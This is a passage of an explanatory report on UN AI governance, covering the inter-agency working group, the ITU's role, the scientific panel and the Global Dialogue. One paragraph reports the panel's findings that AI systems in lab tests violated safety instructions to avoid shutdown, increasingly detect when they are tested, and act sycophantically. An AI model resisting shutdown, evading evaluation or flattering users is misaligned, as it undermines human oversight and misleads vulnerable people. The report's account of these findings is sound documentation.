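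### Was coordination within the UN lacking?

The advisory body found "coordination gaps" inside the UN system as well as outside it. It cited a list of 56 UN-related instruments and documents, based on the list in the white paper. In its view, UN organisations had produced these within their own fields and without an overall strategy, which led to overlaps. No single organisation dealt with AI comprehensively.

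The working group had seen the same instruments as a foundation that a network of agencies could build on. The advisory body also favoured a networked approach and thought that specialised agencies could govern AI well in fields such as health and education. It differed in wanting a permanent office at the centre.

Such an office could take up problems that no single agency covers, but the advisory body did not assess how well existing coordination worked. Its passage on gaps within the UN does not mention the working group, which by then had spent almost four years trying to close them. The number and variety of documents suggest poor coordination but do not prove it, because agencies with different mandates would publish separate guidance on AI in medicine and AI in schools even if they coordinated perfectly.

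The agencies that recommended a network and the advisory body's support staff both had a stake in where coordination was based. A network suited the agencies, while an office in the UN Secretariat suited the support staff, who worked in the technology envoy's office.

### How much the report took from the white paper

Ramos, the working group's co-chair from UNESCO, told the HLCP in October 2024 that the advisory body's final report contained many references to existing UN instruments, based on the white paper's analysis (UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-eighth session*, 2024).

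The final report supports her. It cites the white paper and the survey behind it in a footnote, and credits the white paper for a full-page chart of UN instruments. The cited version is dated 28 February 2024, about two weeks before the HLCP discussed the draft.

At the same meeting, Lamanauskas and a UNESCO representative made the broader claim that the working group's output had been crucial in shaping the advisory body's discussions. The citations show only that the advisory body used the white paper's inventory, partly to argue that the UN lacked coordination. Both documents also draw lessons from aviation, nuclear inspection and climate science, but because influence ran in both directions, the similarities do not show who had the ideas first.

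### What governments adopted in the Compact

World leaders adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the advisory body released its final report. The Compact listed better AI governance as one of its five objectives and committed governments to creating the Panel and the Dialogue. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025, according to IISD (2025), a think tank that follows UN negotiations.

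*UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025), an entry in an OECD policy database, describes the body's recommendations as an inspiration for the Compact. The final report came out only three days before the Compact was adopted, so it can hardly have had much effect, and the body's earlier work is a likelier influence. Its interim report of December 2023 called for regular assessment of AI and scientific consensus, and the body briefed member states in January, March and April 2024.

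Governments were more cautious about the other proposals. They did not create the global fund, though Guterres later presented options for voluntary financing of AI training and resources. The Compact began an intergovernmental process on data but did not adopt the framework the body had outlined. The Dialogue meets once a year, half as often as the body had proposed.

Ramos also credited the working group with important contributions to the Compact. The HLCP's report of the meeting doesn't name any provision that came from the group, and governments, not UN agencies, negotiated the text. The two new bodies met needs that the working group had identified in the white paper, but the advisory body had identified the same needs.

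### The new digital office

Paragraph 72 of the Compact provides for an office to facilitate coordination across the UN system. Ramos described it to the HLCP as "working closely with existing mechanisms". Its remit was broader than that of the advisory body's AI office, because the Compact covers digital cooperation in general. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) took on this role, succeeding the technology envoy's office at the start of 2025. The small team that had supported the advisory body became the core of ODET.

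The ITU already had a large part in two of the "existing mechanisms", the working group and the UN Group on the Information Society. The latter coordinates 31 UN organisations on digital matters and has the ITU as its permanent secretariat. The General Assembly confirmed the ITU in that role in December 2025, according to the ITU's *Collaboration with the United Nations System* (2026). Governments therefore added an office in New York without taking away the ITU's existing coordination work.

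That ITU document, a report to the Council in Bogdan-Martin's name, also shows that the ITU prefers the UN to use existing agencies before the Secretariat takes on similar tasks. It describes a scheme, led by the ITU and the UN Development Programme (UNDP), through which specialised agencies would supply experts to UN teams in individual countries, and lists as one advantage that the scheme could prevent "duplicative mandates within the Secretariat". The passage is about UN reform in general, so it does not show what the ITU wanted from the Compact.

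In practice, ODET coordinates the Panel's secretariat, while the ITU and UNESCO jointly coordinate the Dialogue's.

### One more year for the working group

The HLCP met in Madrid on 7 and 8 October 2024, two weeks after governments adopted the Compact. Ramos and Lamanauskas brought a 12-month plan for the working group. The plan included training for governments, the toolbox of AI guidance from the white paper, more AI expertise inside the UN, and engagement with outsiders through AI for Good and UNESCO's ethics forum. The ITU and UNESCO promised to support it with their own staff or money.

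Committee members agreed to keep the group for 12 months but found the plan too broad. They asked how it would fit with the office proposed in the Compact. They wanted the group to focus on coordinating policy inside the UN and leave practical projects and dealings with governments to others. Inger Andersen, who chaired the HLCP and heads the UN Environment Programme, reminded members that carrying out the Compact was outside the committee's remit and that the UN Secretary-General was leading that work. The co-chairs had to revise their plan, and the committee approved the revision in March 2025.

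In April 2025, following guidance from Guterres as chair of the CEB, Andersen told the HLCP that the group's mandate would not continue beyond the autumn. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fiftieth session* (2025) explains that the mandate would end because the committee's groups are temporary and exist for internal coordination.

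The official explanation is plausible on its own. The HLCP had already closed groups on data governance and on future generations in October 2024, when they finished their tasks, and the AI group had lasted five years, a long time for a temporary body. Guterres may also have wanted AI coordination in his own Secretariat, where ODET had opened only a few months before.

In the August 2025 resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue, the General Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General to support both from existing resources, drawing on capacities across the UN. The resolution specifically named the working group, as CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reports, so governments were now relying on a group that was about to lose its mandate.

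### The AI Resource Hub

The group's main product in its last year under the HLCP was the AI Resource Hub, a public website with a searchable list of AI projects across the UN. UNDP, the ITU and UNESCO built it, and the ITU hosts it on the AI for Good platform. The co-chairs told the HLCP in October 2025 that it would cover more than 700 initiatives from over 50 organisations. The ITU says it listed more than 800 by 2026.

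The hub grew out of the ITU's annual catalogue of UN activities on AI, which listed 406 projects in 2024 and 729 in 2025. Some of that increase may reflect better reporting. The list should help officials see whether another agency is already working on a problem, and the co-chairs hoped it would reduce duplication. The number of entries doesn't measure success, because many of the projects could overlap. The hub also has a different purpose from the toolbox in the white paper, which was meant to organise rules and guidance for governments.

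### "Concluded" or "transitioned"?

The HLCP received the group's final report in Vienna on 2 and 3 October 2025. Lamanauskas and Max Kendrick of UNESCO proposed making the group a stand-alone mechanism outside the committee. They argued that UN organisations still needed to coordinate on AI and to support the Panel and the Dialogue. Members strongly supported the idea, but in its formal decision the committee only thanked the group, took note of its report and concluded its mandate "under the Committee's remit".

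The ITU says that the group has "transitioned into a stable institutional coordination mechanism", with the ITU and UNESCO as co-chairs and supporting secretariat. This is compatible with the CEB's statement that the mandate concluded, because the group's assignment from the HLCP ended but its two lead agencies continued the group with the support of other UN organisations. The CEB dates its page on the group "2020-2025" because the page covers only the period under the HLCP.

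The change affects the group's authority more than the ITU's wording suggests. When the group was under the HLCP, that committee approved its plans, told it to narrow them and could close it. The committee's members welcomed the proposal for a successor but did not formally establish one. The General Assembly's resolution gives the group some recognition by asking the UN Secretary-General to use the group's capacities, but does not define its tasks.

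In Vienna, the co-chairs promised to consult the members on new terms of reference and working methods. The ITU's April 2026 report to its Council describes the new arrangement but does not include those terms or name a body that the group reports to. Until the ITU and UNESCO clarify this, outsiders cannot tell who approves the group's work, or whether the group must still leave practical projects and dealings with governments to others.

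## What part does the ITU play in the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue?

The ITU plays a large part in the Dialogue and a small one in the Panel. It and UNESCO coordinated the joint secretariat that prepared the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the same week as the ITU's AI for Good summit. ODET, the UN Secretariat's digital office, coordinates the Panel's secretariat and will take over the Dialogue's secretariat for the second meeting, in New York in May 2027. The ITU has no vote in either body. Governments created both bodies and appointed the Panel's members, who wrote the Panel's first report. Two ambassadors chaired the Dialogue.

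### The terms of resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025. Their rules are in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and publish an annual summary report and thematic briefs. The reports must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so members can tell governments that nobody has a reliable way to control a certain kind of system, but they cannot recommend a treaty or a licensing rule.

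The UN Secretary-General proposes the scientific panel's members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. At most two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Candidates and members must disclose any interests that could affect their impartiality. Employees of the UN system cannot join, which rules out everyone at the ITU, including Bogdan-Martin. This is stricter than the practice of the advisory body, whose members included the UN's technology envoy.

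The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary. The resolution does not call for a negotiated joint declaration.

Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, a limit similar to the one the working group had suggested. Civilian and military AI are hard to separate, because armed forces can use the same models and chips as everyone else. Guterres made this point when he opened the Dialogue, and he called for a ban on autonomous weapons even though the subject was outside the meeting's mandate.

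The ITU's name appears once in the resolution, in the clause that schedules the first Dialogue back-to-back with AI for Good. Governments required support for the panel and the Dialogue to come from existing resources, with no new budget. They also encouraged voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations, and the UN must make these contributions public. They named the working group as a source of support, but did not name the ITU, UNESCO or ODET as a secretariat.

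### Who did the work

The ITU's only known contribution to the Panel is screening candidates. *UN General Assembly Approves 40-Member AI Panel Over U.S. Objection*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that the ITU, ODET and UNESCO independently reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The UN's record of the appointment mentions only the Secretary-General's recommendation. Neither account shows that the ITU's view changed the list.

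The ITU's work on the Dialogue is much better documented. In the opening session, recorded in UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia credited the joint secretariat with helping to turn the governments' mandate into a meeting. The secretariat also handled practical matters such as late registration requests, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Consultations had begun in January, IT-Online reports.

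The ITU wrote in *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* that it had "coordinated preparations", without mentioning UNESCO in that sentence. Guterres, both co-chairs and Bogdan-Martin credited the ITU and UNESCO together. The co-chairs also had their own staff, and Tammsaar thanked three staff members for 249 days of work.

The General Assembly gave the working group a new task in December 2025, in its review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital development. It asked the group to map AI training and fellowships across the UN, look for gaps and report to the Dialogue. Lamanauskas described this mandate on the second day, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a machine-made transcript.

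Lamanauskas and colleagues from UNESCO and UNDP then presented an expanded AI Resource Hub, with more than 1,000 entries and a new page on training and fellowships. The group had counted 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN organisations, but only 87 involved more than one organisation. The low number of joint initiatives is better evidence of weak coordination than the advisory body's count of UN documents, although some initiatives, such as small training courses, may not need a second organisation.

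Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads ODET, told the opening session that his office was preparing to coordinate the 2027 meeting and would keep working with the ITU and UNESCO. The change in coordination follows the Dialogue's move to New York, where ODET is based. The resolution alternates the Dialogue between Geneva and New York, so the ITU could have an advantage again when a later meeting is held in Geneva, but no clause guarantees it the coordinating role.

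### The American vote against the Panel

The General Assembly appointed the Panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

The United States had requested the vote. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She cited national sovereignty and argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition.

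Ukraine abstained for a different reason. Its representative supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, whose reported links to a state-owned bank he considered a potential conflict of interest.

Taken literally, the American objection does not fit the resolution well. The Panel cannot recommend regulation, the Dialogue cannot impose any, and the United States had let the resolution creating both pass by consensus six months earlier. The objection is stronger as a warning about where the process might lead, since governments are due to agree on priorities for international AI governance in 2027.

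It also matches wider American policy. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026), the White House does not want to give international organisations authority over AI standards that Russia and China could help to shape, but a State Department official saw some use in cooperating on actual harm. Washington has opposed both bodies but has not boycotted them. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the Panel, and the United States sent a White House adviser to the Dialogue.

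### The Panel's first report

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Sonia Livingstone, who had signed the open letter criticising the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission, is also a member.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence of cases in which they do not. Agents are systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision. In laboratory tests, AI systems violated safety instructions so that they would not be shut down. These tests show that such behaviour is possible, but they don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. Leading systems are also getting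 better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes the tests less reliable.

The Panel also described harm that has already happened, including the spread of sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse. It linked sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to reinforce what users already believe, to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. It also found that the industry is concentrated, with the United States holding about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China holding 15%.

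The Panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. Its own report illustrates the problem, since the members wrote it in about a month and a half with figures that ran only to May.

Ressa called the findings the minimum on which all 40 members agreed. The report's disclaimer describes a weaker agreement, a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point. A group that works in either way tends to leave out its members' most alarming and most reassuring claims.

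At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise its work and damage its ability to provide evidence. "The prescribing happens next week in Geneva," Ressa said, according to the United Nations transcript. But the Dialogue had no power to prescribe anything either. Bengio has a good reason for separating science from policy, but the separation only works if another body takes on the policy work, and neither new body has been given that job.

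### Two days in Geneva

Tammsaar and Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, co-chaired the Dialogue. It had sessions on four themes: AI's opportunities and wider effects, the gaps between countries, safety, and human rights. Ministers and other delegates gave national statements, and a final plenary compared the Dialogue with other initiatives on AI governance.

Tammsaar reported more than 4,200 registered participants from nearly 170 member states. The co-chairs' later summary gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Tammsaar's total is probably higher because it counts registrations. About 30 of the 193 nations that Guterres described as taking this step together had no delegation at the Dialogue.

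He asked governments for "common baselines for frontier systems", meaning the most advanced AI, and for shared methods of testing them. He also proposed a pledge under which companies would test any AI system that children can use, with independent oversight.

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) observed in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that, during the preparations, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The two aims overlap more than the ranking suggests. Urvashi Aneja, who runs an Indian research organisation, told the Dialogue that the divide in capacity for oversight was one of the least discussed. A country gains both capacity and safety by learning how to test AI systems, but not by getting cheaper access alone.

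National positions differed too. White House adviser Katie Strickland promoted rapid adoption and economic growth. She argued that companies often understand AI development better than governments do, according to a participant's notes (Richardson, 2026, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue*). The European Union's representative wanted an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Russia's deputy digital minister complained that model developers, cloud providers and chip makers restricted access to advanced technology.

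The co-chairs published their summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence": AI holds great promise if countries weigh it against the risks and build capacity; gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine who can benefit; human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout an AI system's life; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

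None of the four deals specifically with control over advanced AI systems, although this was among the Panel's most serious warnings and one session was devoted to safety. The co-chairs could record agreement only where they found it, and they acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

### What Bogdan-Martin said

Bogdan-Martin spoke briefly at the opening as joint coordinator of the secretariat. She recalled that the internet began to reach homes and businesses in the early 1990s, but a decade passed before the UN's information society summit met in Geneva. She said "we can be proud that the United Nations has moved much faster" on AI, because only three years had passed since generative AI became mainstream.

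The comparison is fair but limited, because it measures the time to a first meeting rather than to a result. Three years is also a long time in AI. The Panel had just reported that agents' ability to complete software tasks was doubling every four to seven months.

She then described the ITU's work with UNESCO and the working group. She cited Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, in which she had counted 34 uses of the word "dialogue", and took from it the idea that people with different interests can still reach basic agreements. She closed by promising that the ITU would support cooperation on AI as it had on every technology since 1865.

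She did not name a specific risk or propose a rule in the speech. Guterres, Bengio and Ressa had covered the dangers at the same session, and a secretariat that must serve every government has reason to avoid taking sides. Even so, the speech was much milder than her warnings of 2023 and 2024.

### Criticism of the Dialogue

The Dialogue placed no new obligations on governments or companies. In a closed discussion two weeks later, some policy experts found the talks abstract and the way forward unclear, according to a summary by Tanner and colleagues. *Dialogue as Governance*, a 2026 piece by legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, noted that many delegations called for coordination or minimal rules but said little about where governments could prevent AI from endangering peace and security.

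The same scholars also defended the Dialogue as the first universal forum on AI governance with a General Assembly mandate, where governments can compare and contest approaches developed in smaller groups such as the G7. This matters most to the many countries those groups left out. Several of the experts whom Tanner and colleagues summarise saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance. That is a good reason to hold the meeting but a weak reason to rely on it for safety, because the countries that gained a voice are mostly not the ones where companies develop the most advanced models.

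The scholars found no reference to human rights in the statements by Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay explicitly supported an approach based on human rights law. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 at the February vote, so the bloc's silence does not show that all its members oppose such an approach.

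The co-chairs still listed human rights as an area of convergence, but no government had to sign their summary. A smaller group of like-minded states could have agreed on stronger language, though it would not have had to persuade the governments that left rights out. The scholars thought the theme most likely to produce commitments was access to AI and the ability to govern it.

Access to the meeting was also unequal. According to Richardson, African participants complained that frequent visa refusals keep their experts out of international discussions. Linda Bonyo, who heads a digital law organisation in Nairobi, objected that too many discussions on AI governance take place in Geneva. The resolution left travel support for people from developing countries to voluntary donors.

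More than 1,000 organisations from outside government nevertheless took part, and the UN had received over 1,500 written submissions. Participation was broad for an intergovernmental meeting, and wider than the membership of the ITU's own Global Commission. But an open invitation is of limited use to people who cannot get a visa, and they cannot reply to ministers through a written submission. The move to New York will not solve this, since foreign participants will need permission to enter the United States.

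### New York and the 2027 review

The second Dialogue will take place on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (12 November 2026).

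They have a harder task than their predecessors. The resolution requires them to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priority areas for international AI governance. These understandings would not be binding, but governments would have to accept the wording, which they did not have to do with the Geneva summary. The American objections could make agreement difficult, particularly if the co-chairs seek consensus.

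The Panel has begun to publish thematic briefs and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027, in time to inform the New York meeting. The common understandings will then contribute to the General Assembly's review of the Compact, scheduled for September 2027.

That review could decide the future of both bodies. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some experts believed that the Dialogue had a mandate for only one more meeting. The resolution is less clear, because it provides for a Dialogue every year but arranges only the first two. During the review, the General Assembly "may" consider whether both bodies' terms of reference should continue. The current Panel members' terms run until 11 February 2029.
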